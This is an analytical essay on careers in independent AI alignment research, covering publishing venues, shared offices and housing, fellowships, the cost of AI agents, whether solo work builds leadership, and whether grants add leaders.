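Researchers who let other people's approval guide their choices may end up pursuing approval instead of quality. If a few respected people decide what counts as good research, the safest way to earn respect is to work on what they like. Newcomers who succeed this way then reward the same taste in others. *How do we know that good research is good* contrasts someone with a new conceptual idea, who has to persuade people first, with an unknown inventor in the early days of flight, who could prove a flying machine worked by flying it.

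tsvibt, who spent about ten years on what the post calls the hard problem, argues that the most important problems also tend to be illegible, meaning that it is difficult to show others what the problem is or that anyone has made progress. People who work on them therefore get less funding and mentoring, and fewer collaborators. The advice is to defer as little as possible, and to notice when one secretly hopes an idea is good because it would bring money or recognition.

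*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* uses "legible" in a slightly different sense, to describe problems that company leaders and governments can understand. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving it may then only bring the release forward, before the problems they don't understand are solved. If that is right, the projects that are easiest to explain to a funder could be among the least useful.

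*rant on LW culture about how to do research* argues that this way of talking does harm. The writer had absorbed from LessWrong the idea that one should work out, from nothing, how to align a superintelligence, and as a result did nothing or only loosely related work. In an alignment programme, they then saw researchers building on earlier papers, learning from experiments and making modest improvements. They came to think that the forum's culture discouraged scholarship, well-defined projects and practice on simpler versions of a problem.

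Krueger, in *Publish or perish* (2023), urged researchers outside universities to write proper papers for machine learning venues, and suggested that their funding might have to depend on it. He added, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from more skilled people who might show their work is wrong. A commenter who writes for both forums and journals agreed that people easily mistake their work for real progress when reviewers would quickly demolish it, often because it repeats something the author hasn't read. Transformer reports a similar complaint from language-processing researchers, who say trainees in interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods.

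Byrnes objected, in reply to Krueger, that for some people and projects, preparing conference papers could halve the amount of research they did or change what they chose to study. He was already in touch with many neuroscientists without publishing in their journals. Some had told him he might be the first person outside their own circle and the referees to read their paper in detail. Another point, from a reply to the *rant*, is that good experiments aren't always possible, and moving to a problem that allows them leaves the original one unsolved.

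Supporters of independent judgement also disagree about whether reputation has to matter so much. One commenter on *How do we know that good research is good* observed that people who get 67 times 23 wrong can ask for an argument and correct themselves, regardless of who is most respected. The commenter thought alignment should work this way too, and called reliance on reputation a failure. The post's author doubted that the example extends to anything as hard as alignment research.

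Illegibility may well explain why some good work goes unrecognised, but it would explain the neglect of confused work equally well, so a researcher can't treat a lack of recognition as a sign of depth. tsvibt also suggests reading some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's technical writing on alignment and not much else, because the field has failed to solve its problems or even state them well. That may be enough reading for someone with ten years of work behind them, but a beginner who follows the advice loses the easiest protection against repeating old mistakes. Krueger's advice is safer for most people, provided the venue's reviewers understand the subject.

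The Alignment Journal aims to be such a venue. It has begun inviting submissions, and Kosoy is one of its senior editors. The journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to have one reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The editors will consider conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong". They also want more negative results, which could give an independent researcher somewhere to publish a well-understood dead end. They will usually reject essays that propose an agenda without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

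After *An Alignment Journal* first announced the journal, a reader asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy, which the reader considered central to alignment. The reply was that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new journal, but that a journal that excluded the work that matters would not be worth starting.

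## Which kinds of support can replace what an organisation provides?

Journals can judge an independent researcher's finished papers, but an organisation also provides daily contact with colleagues, a manager, payroll, computing and usually a team working on the same problem. Independent researchers can now get most of these separately. Desk space is fairly cheap and easy to find in a few cities, but long-term supervision is scarce even for those who can pay for it.

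### Offices and housing

A shared office rents desks to people from different organisations, who eat together and can interrupt each other with questions. FAR Labs, run by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, opened in downtown Berkeley in March 2023. About six months later, it had around 30 members, mostly from four organisations, and was aiming for 40 to 50. It gave organisations priority and had room for perhaps a handful of new independent members. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, and longer-term members pay rates that cover the running costs. Someone on a six-month grant could therefore try the office for four weeks, paying only for travel and housing.

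The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened that September, argued that ordinary offices can't offer help setting up software or ten minutes of criticism of a new interpretability idea. An early LISA funding proposal put the basic cost of an office for 120 researchers at $1.22 million a year. That is about $10,000 each, a tenth of what Linchuan Zhang allowed for a year of one person's independent work ($100,000). Donors subsidise the office, so users don't bear the whole cost. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of about $1.6 million for general support.

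LISA has become harder for a solo researcher to use every day. An older membership list had a resident category for individuals, but LISA's *Membership overview* has only visiting members and organisations. Visiting members can reserve a desk occasionally, an option meant for people who mainly work elsewhere. Both offices thus favour people who already belong to an organisation, although independent researchers need the company more.

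LISA asserted that individual researchers are less productive when they work alone, but gave no measurements. Its evidence that its office helps is *Testimonials Individual Researchers*, a page where one MATS fellow calls the office much better than the alternative, but people who found the office distracting are unlikely to appear there.

Housing support also lowers the amount a researcher needs to live on. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, houses 15 to 20 people in Blackpool, England. It charges £0 to £900 a month for a room and vegan food, and gives stipends to some residents who need them. A first stay lasts up to six weeks and can be extended by up to three months at a time, to a maximum of 12 months. Applicants don't need credentials, and most hear back within two weeks.

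In its Manifund appeal, CEEALAR put its cost at just under $1,000 per resident per month, compared with $5,500 for a funded independent researcher. The real saving is smaller than those figures suggest, because the grant has to cover all of a researcher's expenses and a room with meals doesn't. The cost also seems to have risen. The 2026 budget of £270,000, which includes some new programmes, comes to £1,125 a month for each of 20 residents, or about $1,480.

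*CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) claims that residents were 106% more productive than they would have been elsewhere. The appeal doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and residents can only guess what they would have done otherwise. An earlier staff estimate is more useful. Staff knew something about roughly 200 past guests and thought at least half still worked in effective altruism. They guessed that at least a third of that half, some 33 people, could not have started or continued without the hotel, and that about ten were in high-impact roles. The estimate appears in replies posted for Colbourn on the appeal's Manifund page, with an apology for the lack of firm data. Many of these guests weren't working on AI.

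CEEALAR's hotel has one advantage over a fund that reads applications. Its staff live and work alongside residents, so they can watch how someone thinks and handles setbacks before offering a longer stay. This makes it less risky to take a chance on someone with no track record. However, CEEALAR admits that some residents drift when they have too little structure. It planned regular check-ins, mentoring and a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people. One commenter objected that the field already had plenty of fellowships and lacked places where people could work without constantly having to impress funders. That freedom would suit someone like John Wentworth, who was glad to set his own direction, but Richard Möhn wanted a mentor and would probably have gained more from the structure.

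CEEALAR's finances are also shaky. In 2024, it had just over a month of money left when an emergency grant arrived (CEEALAR, 2024). By November 2025 its reserves had fallen again, to four months, and the hotel's original nineteenth-century roof was at risk of collapse. It was still operating in July 2026, when it advertised for a new director to run the hotel and plan a much larger site in London.

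Foresight Institute typically grants $30,000 to $100,000 for work at its hubs, and it considers applicants who want funding alone only in exceptional cases. The 2026 call covered community-owned computing, cooperation between people and AI systems, and AI-driven science. A project on the mathematics of agents would have been hard to fit into those areas. Applications closed on October 31 and review takes about three months, so applicants should hear around the end of January 2027. Unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback.

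### Mentoring

Fellowships are the closest substitute for a manager. The mentor, usually employed elsewhere, helps the fellow choose a question and corrects the work as it develops. MATS ran its autumn 2026 fellowship in Berkeley and London from September 28 to December 4. It provided $5,000 a month for living expenses, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing and meals.

Other programmes offer similar support. Pivotal's nine-week mentored AI safety research programme in London provides a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, at least £2,500 of computing, and desks and meals at LISA. Most fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. LASR Labs usually finds supervisors at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo and British universities.

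About 70% of recent Pivotal fellows went on to fully funded extensions of up to six months. This is encouraging for applicants who worry about what happens after the nine-week fellowship, but it doesn't show that mentoring improved anyone's research, because Pivotal had selected these people and they might have found funding anyway. Even with the longest extension, a fellow gets about eight months in total, while a doctoral student normally has a supervisor for several years.

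LISA once proposed something closer to a job. Its most expensive funding option included ten research fellowships of about $100,000 a year each, no more than the cost of Zhang's person-year of independent work. Fellows would have met the research director every two weeks for criticism and advice, and reported progress every three months. With ten fellows, the director would have had five meetings a week, which seems manageable. But finding a director who understood ten different projects well enough to criticise them would be harder than finding the money.

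### Payroll, legal work and computing

Paperwork is the easiest thing to hand over, because it hardly matters who does it. A fiscal sponsor checks that the money is spent on charitable purposes, keeps the accounts and pays the researcher. Some sponsors also act as an employer of record, which legally employs the researcher and handles tax and payroll while someone else directs the work. Robert Miles had a sponsor, while Möhn did his own accounts.

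Sponsorship increasingly comes as part of a larger package. In Cambridge, England, *AI Safety Research Accelerator* offered a week of help with research proposals, a route to funding and fiscal sponsorship, with applications due by April 5, 2026. Participants could look for collaborators or work alone. LISA described its sponsorship and employment services as upcoming when it announced the office. Sponsors can spare grantees a lot of distraction but can't pay them after their grants run out.

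Computing credits can replace a laboratory's computers. Thinking Machines Lab offers credits for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its suggested projects include testing whether a model's safeguards survive later training, and finding out when narrow harmful training causes wider misbehaviour. A solo researcher could attempt either, and the company accepts that negative results on lasting safeguards would be useful. The credits would have been little help to Alex Altair, because his work on optimisation was theoretical.

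### Finding co-founders

An incubator brings would-be founders together, gives them mentors and introduces them to donors. Catalyze ran its pilot in London in the winter of 2024–25 and presented eleven organisations at the end. At least six of them listed a single founder. The pilot may have helped those founders start something, but it hadn't given them an initial team. The organisations also asked for far more than an individual grant. Wiser Human, which has two co-founders and tests ways of controlling untrustworthy AI systems, wanted $400,000. Some of the eleven had already raised money from Catalyze's network of donors, though it is unclear how many could have done so without it.

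Co-founders sometimes meet without anyone trying to match them. The organisers of ML4Good UK, an AI safety training camp, met at CEEALAR, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. By late 2025, ML4Good had an 18-month grant to run 18 camps.

Newer programmes connect founding more closely with research. MATS added a founding and field-building track in autumn 2026. PIBBSS and Iliad, two groups that support alignment research, planned a six-week residency for 2026 where residents would explore mathematical approaches with established mentors. The organisers hoped residents would then raise money to start research groups or support other projects. Six weeks is long enough to learn whether two people enjoy working together, but much shorter than the six-month trial Marius Hobbhahn recommended for new groups.

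| Need | Provider | Price or size | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | FAR Labs | Free for four weeks, then at cost | Taking applications in November 2026 |
| Colleagues | LISA | About $10,000 a year per researcher | Providing desks to Pivotal in 2026 |
| Housing | CEEALAR | £0 to £900 a month | Recruiting a director in July 2026 |
| Office, money and computing | Foresight Institute | $30,000 to $100,000 | Applications closed October 31, 2026 |
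| Mentoring | MATS | $5,000 stipend and $8,000 computing a month | Cohort finished December 4, 2026 |
| Computing | Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits | Grants announced August 2026 |
| Co-founders | Catalyze | 11 organisations | Pilot in winter 2024–25 |

The evidence on Catalyze is the oldest, so someone who wants a co-founder now should check whether it is still recruiting before relying on it. Nearly all the offices and hubs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain or Berlin, so they would do little for someone in Möhn's position.

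### What AI agents cost

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could make some of this support unnecessary. If one person with agents can do a team's work, a grantee has less need for engineers or co-founders. Foresight already prefers projects that use AI to automate work over projects that need large team budgets. In 2025, two founders in Catalyze's pilot were also planning to rely on AI. Jacques Thibodeau expected more than 99% of his company's employees to be AIs, and Ronak Mehta wanted $100,000 to build quickly for six months, with much of it going to running AI models.

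In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which are what outside customers would pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Mink reports in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that the median had only just passed $600 in mid-August. It therefore roughly quadrupled in two months, which fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

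| AI use per working day | Cost over 250 days | Compared with a $100,000 stipend |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $5,000 | 5% |
| $600 (OpenAI median, mid-August) | $150,000 | 1.5 times |
| $2,400 (OpenAI median, October) | $600,000 | 6 times |
| $23,000 (heaviest users) | $5.75 million | 57 times |

At the October rate, Mehta's $100,000 would last 42 working days, and the LTFF's average grant of about $38,000 would last 16. An independent researcher who wanted to work like the median OpenAI researcher would need about $700,000 a year including the stipend, which few funders of individuals would consider.

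But this is a poor estimate of what an independent researcher needs. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its researchers have less reason to economise. Many of them also run large training experiments that nobody would attempt on an individual grant. Someone doing conceptual research might get most of the benefit from a few long exchanges with a model each day, which could fit within the $20 row. The price of the same ability may also fall, although people seem to use far more agents as they improve.

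The agents already do a substantial amount of research work. OpenAI estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A researcher who can quickly spot a failed attempt gains a lot from the agents, but a beginner still learning the basics of machine learning may not notice the failure and has no colleague to point it out.

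AI agents can most easily replace engineering help like that Jay Bailey gave Joseph Bloom. They may also let a solo researcher finish a convincing experiment before the next grant application is due. But Mink notes that the big AI companies get early access to new models and have large budgets to run them. An independent researcher could produce much more than in 2023 and still fall further behind a company on the same experiment. This is a reason for independent researchers to choose questions that companies neglect or that don't need much computing.

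AI agents do less to turn a productive researcher into a leader, because leading requires other people. Having a hundred agents work on an agenda would show only that the researcher could pay for them, not that the agenda had persuaded even one skilled person to join.

### Supervision and a shared agenda

Even the longest mentoring on offer, a MATS fellowship with a full year's extension, ends within about 18 months. After that, an independent researcher depends on experienced people helping for free. Evan Hubinger's role in many other people's careers suggests that they do help, but they have their own work, and nobody has to replace them when they get busy, whereas in an organisation someone takes over when a manager leaves.

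Funding for supervision mostly goes to organisations that employ or train people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes FAR.AI's plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to mentor at least 20 fellows a year. FAR.AI also makes grants to academics and independent researchers, but for now it considers only people nominated by established experts. The four current recipients it lists are all at universities. Someone without contacts would find it easier to get a fellowship than a grant.

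A shared agenda is even harder to supply from outside an organisation. Members of a research team need each other's results, so they have a strong reason to read a colleague's draft and say when it is wrong. People who only share an office have less reason to do this, because their own projects don't suffer if the draft is bad. LISA supports a wide range of agendas so that they won't all fail for the same reason. This is sensible for the field, but it makes researchers there less likely to have someone nearby working on the same question.

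Separate grants can occasionally produce a team, as the LTFF's did around Alexander Turner. A funder could try this deliberately by choosing an agenda and an experienced researcher first, then offering grants of a year or more to people who want to work with that researcher. This would cost about as much as funding the same people separately, but each grantee would give up some of the freedom that attracts people to independent work.

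## Does independent work build the ability to lead?

A team built around an experienced researcher needs someone who has already learned to lead. Some people think working alone is good preparation because it forces researchers to set their own direction. Others think people should learn research in a group first. People on both sides rarely say which part of leading they mean, although a solo researcher practises some parts every week and others almost never.

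### Six parts of leading an agenda

| Part | Practice from working alone | Practice as a junior member of a group |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Constant | Little at first, though the person sees how others choose |
| Judging other people's work | Optional, mostly through reading and comments | Regular, because colleagues share drafts and results |
| Defending a direction | Frequent, mostly in writing | Some, though the group's leader does most of it |
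| Recruiting | Almost none | Some, through interviews and trial projects |
| Supervising | None, except through mentoring on the side | Some, with interns and newer colleagues |
| Raising money | Frequent, in small amounts | Rare |

The entries for groups are general expectations about research organisations. Nobody seems to have measured them in alignment.

Working alone gives researchers the most practice in choosing problems, but practice helps only if they find out which choices were good, and they often don't. Groups struggle with this too. In a May 2026 discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform*, one participant recalled that MATS had worked hard, at least until 2024, to develop its fellows' research taste, meaning their sense of which problems and methods deserve time. This participant thought the results were mixed, while another thought the effort had failed because nobody had a good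 way to check whether anyone's taste had improved.

Few people are good at judging other people's research. A participant in the same discussion guessed that only a few dozen could seriously evaluate the more ambitious proposals, and that the ones they would most trust were the same 10 to 20 people they wanted for all the other work. Braun added that leading interpretability researchers are asked to assess far fewer funding proposals than they could handle. A funder could pay experienced independent researchers to assess some proposals, which would give them practice they otherwise lack.

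Independent work leaves the largest gaps in recruiting and supervising. Someone can work alone for years without turning down a candidate, telling a colleague that a project isn't working, or rearranging the work after someone leaves. Wentworth and Hobbhahn had both held individual grants, but they learned this part of the job by working with other people. Wentworth got some practice by mentoring at MATS, and Hobbhahn mentored seven students in the year he founded Apollo.

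Grant applications teach people to ask for money. In a comment on *Consider giving money to people, not projects*, one donor describes giving thousands of dollars to friends who were short of money while doing important work. A strong majority later won big grants or contracts from respected organisations, always after years of improving their projects and making them easier for outsiders to understand. This suggests people can learn to raise large sums after a small, informal start. But the donor doesn't say how many friends there were, and chose people they already thought highly of.

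### The case for starting alone

Wentworth makes the fullest case for independence in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He argues that alignment researchers disagree about what the main questions are as well as how to answer them. He compares the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and often spent as much effort responding to rival schools as studying nature. In Wentworth's view, such a field needs new ways to frame its problems, and a researcher without an employer doesn't have to fit into an existing agenda.

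In the guide, Wentworth asks newcomers to do much of what the leader of an agenda does. They should be able to say what the most important problems in the field are and how they plan to solve them, two questions he takes from the mathematician Richard Hamming. Wentworth thinks the most common mistake is to have no answer. He also advises people to use knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. Otherwise they are likely to have the same ideas as everyone else.

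They then have to defend the plan in public. Wentworth wants them to explain, with plenty of examples, why they chose the problem, what success would look like, and how experiments might test a theoretical idea. He warns that inventing an argument for a choice afterward doesn't improve the choice, so they should first work out a strategy they believe in. This is useful training because a leader who can't explain why a problem matters will struggle to persuade anyone to work on it.

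Wentworth needed only about a day to write a grant application because he had already made most of the case in his posts. He summarises Habryka's view that a successful applicant usually has a convincing application, a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing that shows they understand the problem. He expected most newcomers to rely on the writing. Being able to write this way should still be useful now that the LTFF has closed, but a fund manager who reads the same forum is easier to persuade than a stranger. Transformer describes how young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the AI safety community. Someone who has done all three may have had little practice defending their work to sceptical outsiders.

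Wentworth's guide supports the claim that independent work gives practice in choosing problems, defending a direction and raising modest sums. It has no advice on recruiting or supervising. It is mainly for people who already have the technical skills, which Wentworth says probably means a graduate-level education. He never went to graduate school, but he says his undergraduate courses looked much like a PhD programme. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and tried several things before getting his first grant a year later. He thought someone with his background who knew what they wanted could have done it in a few months.

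The guide may also discourage people who would do well. Byrnes commented that he would never have dared to say he was aiming for a major contribution, and told readers like him not to let Wentworth scare them away. Wentworth added this to the guide and accepted that people could get started in other ways. Confidence helps people attempt a new agenda but isn't evidence that they can lead one.

One commenter on *Consider giving money to people, not projects* asked about a common belief that most people do worse alignment research alone than in an organisation. Another replied that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organisations, but accepted that many people who work alone never make progress and that organisations get steadier output from the people they hire.

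The two views can both be true if results vary more among people who work alone. Suppose, for example, that research quality follows a bell curve in each group, with 0 as the average for people in organisations:

| | In an organisation | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share above 2 (outstanding) | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Share below −1 (poor) | 16% | 37% |

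In this example, a person working alone is worse off on average and more than twice as likely to do poor work, but also about twice as likely to do outstanding work. If a fifth of all researchers worked alone, they would produce about a third of the outstanding work, which is more than their share but not most of it. The commenter's claim would hold only if the difference were larger or there were more independent researchers.

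The claim also depends on what counts as independent. The commenter's examples of very small organisations were Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which they described as teams of three or four people. Everyone in a team that small probably has colleagues who know the work well and a say in its direction, so the comment supports working in small groups more than working alone. It is also one person's impression, and they didn't list the work they considered best.

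The same commenter thought that jobs at AI companies had drawn many alignment researchers into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. In the commenter's view, people who got stuck on hard alignment problems often moved into ordinary engineering, and university researchers could also drift towards work that brought academic prestige. *Who aligns the alignment researchers* also argues that incentives push people and organisations towards capabilities, though it finds the problem clearer for organisations. If so, someone could learn to manage a large team at an AI company but end up leading it in capabilities research instead of alignment.

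This is a serious objection to joining an AI company first, but a weak one to joining a small nonprofit. The evidence is again mostly about people the commenter knew or had heard of. One was a promising researcher who had moved to a company and was writing a document to convince colleagues about which research mattered. The commenter thought this less valuable than the person's earlier research. That may be right, but writing the document is also practice in defending a direction to people who don't already agree, which a solo researcher seldom gets.

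### The case for joining a group first

Adam Gleave gave the main argument for groups in the LTFF's 2020 question session. He thought new research fields were especially hard to grow because the only successful ways he had seen to teach research were forms of apprenticeship, such as a PhD, a residency or work in an experienced team. He thought senior researchers could teach more people if someone took over their other tasks, but doubted this would more than double a field's growth rate.

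Gleave thought most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year if they were to mentor new staff properly. At that rate, an organisation takes roughly two and a half to seven years to double in size. He therefore saw individual grants partly as a way to give talented people room to develop in the meantime, and perhaps to found organisations of their own.

Gleave expected the growth of organisations to overtake the growth in new talent, probably within three to seven years (between late 2023 and late 2027). That doesn't seem to have happened yet. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, nearly tripling each year. Many applicants may not be ready for research, but even if organisations grew 30% a year, they would be far too slow to keep up. Independent work has therefore had to serve as a bridge for longer than he expected, and some people may spend years doing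 it without the mentoring he considered essential.

Linda Linsefors disagreed with him about how much mentoring people need. She pointed out that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no mentors in AI safety, and that independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. She saw an organisation as, in a way, a collaboration between independent researchers that had become permanent. The founders' example is a good reply to anyone who thinks independent researchers can't become leaders, but it doesn't show that many will, since it counts only the founders who succeeded. Some founders may also have learned how to do research from mentors in other subjects, as Byrnes did in physics.

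A similar dispute began the following June, when Jonas Vollmer (2021) wrote in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* that great grants were hard to find. A reader called xccf objected that great grants might not be the same as grants the managers liked. The managers seemed sceptical of independent researchers, although Sempere's evaluation had found that independent researchers did better than organisations. That evaluation was small and judged projects, so it is weak evidence on whether independent work builds the ability to lead, but it is closer to data than most of what the two sides offered.

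Habryka and Vollmer both rejected the description. Habryka knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. He expected great things from some of them, but thought independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who could waste their abilities and have a bad time. Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, said the managers thought independent research was really hard "psychologically and intellectually" and wanted to avoid funding people to work alone if they would do much better in an organisation. But he believed the highest-rated grant the LTFF had ever made was for independent research.

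The rating Vollmer mentioned may reflect what LTFF managers expected from the grant rather than what the grantee achieved. Managers scored applications from −5 to +5, with 0 for no impact, before deciding on them, and he may have meant those scores. He didn't name the recipient. Wentworth's 2021 grant would fit, since most of the managers gave it the highest possible score, but by then he had already been an independent researcher for more than a year. A high rating for someone with that experience is no reason to send a beginner to work alone.

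xccf thought applicants were better placed than busy grantmakers to decide between working alone and joining an organisation, because they knew their own psychology, interests and options. Grantmakers also get little honest criticism from people who want their money. This is a fair warning, but an applicant who has never worked in a research group can't easily know what they would learn there. Möhn realised only after several years how much he had needed a mentor. Managers see many more careers than any applicant does, though they often lose track of how those careers turn out.

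In the same thread, xccf also argued that funders who hesitate to support people working alone may steer them into doctorates, which can also waste people's abilities and make them miserable, and which last five to ten times as long (two and a half to five years, if the comparison is with a six-month grant). xccf thought the LTFF was signalling that graduate school was the normal route when it funded graduate students whose work had little to do with its aims.

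Habryka replied that he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. He believed the LTFF had funded far fewer people for graduate school, but would have had to count to be sure. He also denied that the risk grows in proportion to the programme's length, since many students leave when it doesn't suit them. xccf accepted this and suggested telling independent grantees that they too could stop early and return the rest of the money. That would be an easy improvement, and might have helped Bailey, who felt committed to six months of research that didn't suit him.

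Gleave had recommended a doctorate on any AI topic with good supervision, followed by a job doing more useful work. He thought this was probably the best way to train most of the additional junior people at the time, although it would take three to five years. Ozzie Gooen agreed with the advice but felt bad about it. He thought many AI programmes were decent enough, but graduate school in some other fields, such as philosophy and parts of economics, could be slow and demotivating and occasionally caused lasting psychological harm. For someone who hopes to lead, the wait is easier to justify if the supervisor also lets them choose problems and guide younger students. A doctorate spent only on the supervisor's problems would leave them with much the same gaps as a junior job.

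### Whether the field rewards ambition

A researcher who leads a new agenda usually has to work on it before most people think it is worthwhile. In the May 2026 discussion, Braun, an interpretability researcher, wished the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and said jobs and funding were biased against doing so. He thanked people who had taken such risks without much money or recognition, including those whose work hadn't succeeded.

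Braun's examples included Byrnes's work, agent foundations, some interpretability, and deep learning theory, which tries to explain mathematically how neural networks learn. He acknowledged that all of these directions had some funding, but guessed that Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company. A gap that large also makes recruiting difficult, because the leader of an unfashionable agenda has to persuade skilled people to give up most of what they could earn. Solo researchers have no experience of this, since they have only had to persuade themselves.

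Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that jobs discourage ambition, because many are at AI companies that push people towards problems that matter to the company now. He didn't really agree about funding, and pointed out that Byrnes has funding. He also doubted that more ambition would help. He was glad that people had tried ARC's research, but thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. He thought the ambitious mood in interpretability had made the work worse, and that LessWrong readers were too easily impressed by bold new directions.

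A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving gave the only substantial figure in the discussion. They could quickly recall about $40 million in grants over the previous year, some of it not yet paid out, for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety, by people who knew the LessWrong literature well. At Zhang's rate of $100,000 a year, that would pay for 400 person-years of independent work, though the grantmaker didn't say how much went to individuals. They didn't think the figure settled the dispute, but it does show that funders are willing to spend heavily on some ambitious work.

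The more important disagreement for this question is about who should be ambitious. One participant observed that people with ambitious research programmes tend to have less experience, even though ambitious research is harder to do well. Another guessed that the typical AI safety researcher is new to the field and perhaps to research, and shouldn't be much more ambitious. Braun agreed that narrow projects are valuable, especially for new researchers, because they give faster feedback. He called his opening remark about the typical researcher a rough guess. He also said he had meant the post as a thank-you and wasn't claiming that grantmakers could easily fix the problem.

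So even the person who argued for more ambition would start beginners on narrow work. An individual grant makes it easy to do the opposite, since nobody stops a newcomer from spending six months on the hardest problem. Altair did roughly that and eventually founded a group, but he produced little in his first year. Someone who wants to learn from independent work could begin with a question small enough to finish, then explain how the result relates to a larger one.

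### Alone first or in a group first

Learning research in a group before working alone could settle part of the dispute. Wentworth was mainly addressing people with graduate-level skills, while Gleave was worried about training juniors. People who start in a group can use its training when they later choose their own problems. They would still need to learn to recruit and manage, unless they had supervised people before leaving the group.

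Someone who works independently first, and joins an organisation with an agenda they have already defended in public, knows what they want to work on and may be less likely to drift into whatever the employer needs. But the researcher who moved to an AI company and ended up writing to persuade colleagues had also arrived with promising work. The risk of drift is probably lower in a small research nonprofit than in a large company. This route also requires an organisation willing to hire someone with their own plans.

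Careers in this field don't clearly favour starting in a group or starting independently. Of the six grantees who reached leading roles, Byrnes had worked in research groups first, and Turner and Hobbhahn held grants during their PhDs. Wentworth, Altair and Bloom did independent alignment research before they led anything and had never had a job in an alignment group. People who stalled had also started in both ways. Möhn had been a research student, and the data scientist who wanted colleagues had previously led a team.

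No one on either side has counted how many grantees became leaders. Gleave's growth rates and Braun's tenfold pay gap are estimates, and the claims about who does the best work are impressions. Sempere's evaluation has data, but only about projects. A direct test would compare how many grantees with and without research training were in leading roles five or more years later. If the true rates were 20% and 10%, the study would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

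Even the LTFF may not have supported 400 suitable people. A smaller study could still detect a very large difference, and it could also record whether each person had supervised anyone before founding a group, which might matter more than whether they had worked alone. Neither order can settle the disagreement between Braun and Shlegeris, because they differ about which research is worth leading.

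Some people can work independently and with others at the same time, as Hobbhahn did by combining a PhD, a grant and a mentor at MATS. Part-time grants would let people already in research groups do something similar, working on a problem they chose themselves for part of the week and with colleagues for the rest.

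## Do the grants produce leaders, or pick people who would have led anyway?

Someone who led an agenda after receiving an individual grant may have needed the money, or may have been someone who would have led one without it. Wentworth, Byrnes and Turner had all impressed experienced readers before their first grants, so their success alone doesn't show how much the grants helped.

### The cost of an added leader

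Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $50,000 each, and 20 of the grantees later reach leading roles. (The LTFF's lifetime average was about $43,000, based on EA Funds' totals.) The fund has spent $5 million, or $250,000 per leader. But if 15 of the 20 would have led without a grant, the money produced only five leaders, at $1 million each.

Someone patient enough could count the real equivalent of the 20. The 15 has to be estimated by comparison with people who got no grant, and small errors in that estimate matter a lot.

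| Would have led anyway | Leaders added | Cost per added leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $250,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 15 | 5 | $1 million |
| 18 | 2 | $2.5 million |

The calculation doesn't include the time gained when a grant helps someone start leading sooner. If each of the 15 started a year sooner because of the grant, and leaders typically stay for ten years, the fund bought 65 years of leadership instead of 50. The cost per year falls from $100,000 to about $77,000.

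In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Adam Gleave wrote that the fund's grants to doctoral students had probably most often just got them into a PhD sooner, and that it was quite rare for the fund to change someone's career. Talented students usually found money elsewhere, for instance from a supervisor's grants.

He still saw a case for topping up low stipends. He expected an extra $20,000 a year to give a student two to eight more productive hours a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 for each extra hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200. So a grant can be worth making even if it adds no leader. An independent researcher with no other income probably depends on the grant more than a doctoral student does, although Altair worked on optimisation for a year before the LTFF funded him.

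One reader of the April 2019 round estimated that 87% of the recommended grants would have found no other donor. Even if that was right, some of those people might have done the work without a grant, on savings or in their evenings, as Byrnes did for about two years.

### Who applies, and whom managers choose

People who apply for individual grants are self-selected: they know the fund exists, want to do the work, and can live with an uncertain income. Many would have achieved more than the average person in their field without a grant, so comparing grantees with people who never applied exaggerates the grants' effect. But people with good research jobs have little reason to apply, and their absence lowers the share of grantees who go on to lead.

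The fund could do little about this. In its August 2019 grant report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), Habryka wrote that he mostly had to pick from whoever applied, and that he often recommended a project because it was the only one of its kind. Four years later, in a public question session that Zhang (2023) hosted, the fund's short answer to why it supported so few people in developing countries was that it received few relevant applications from them.

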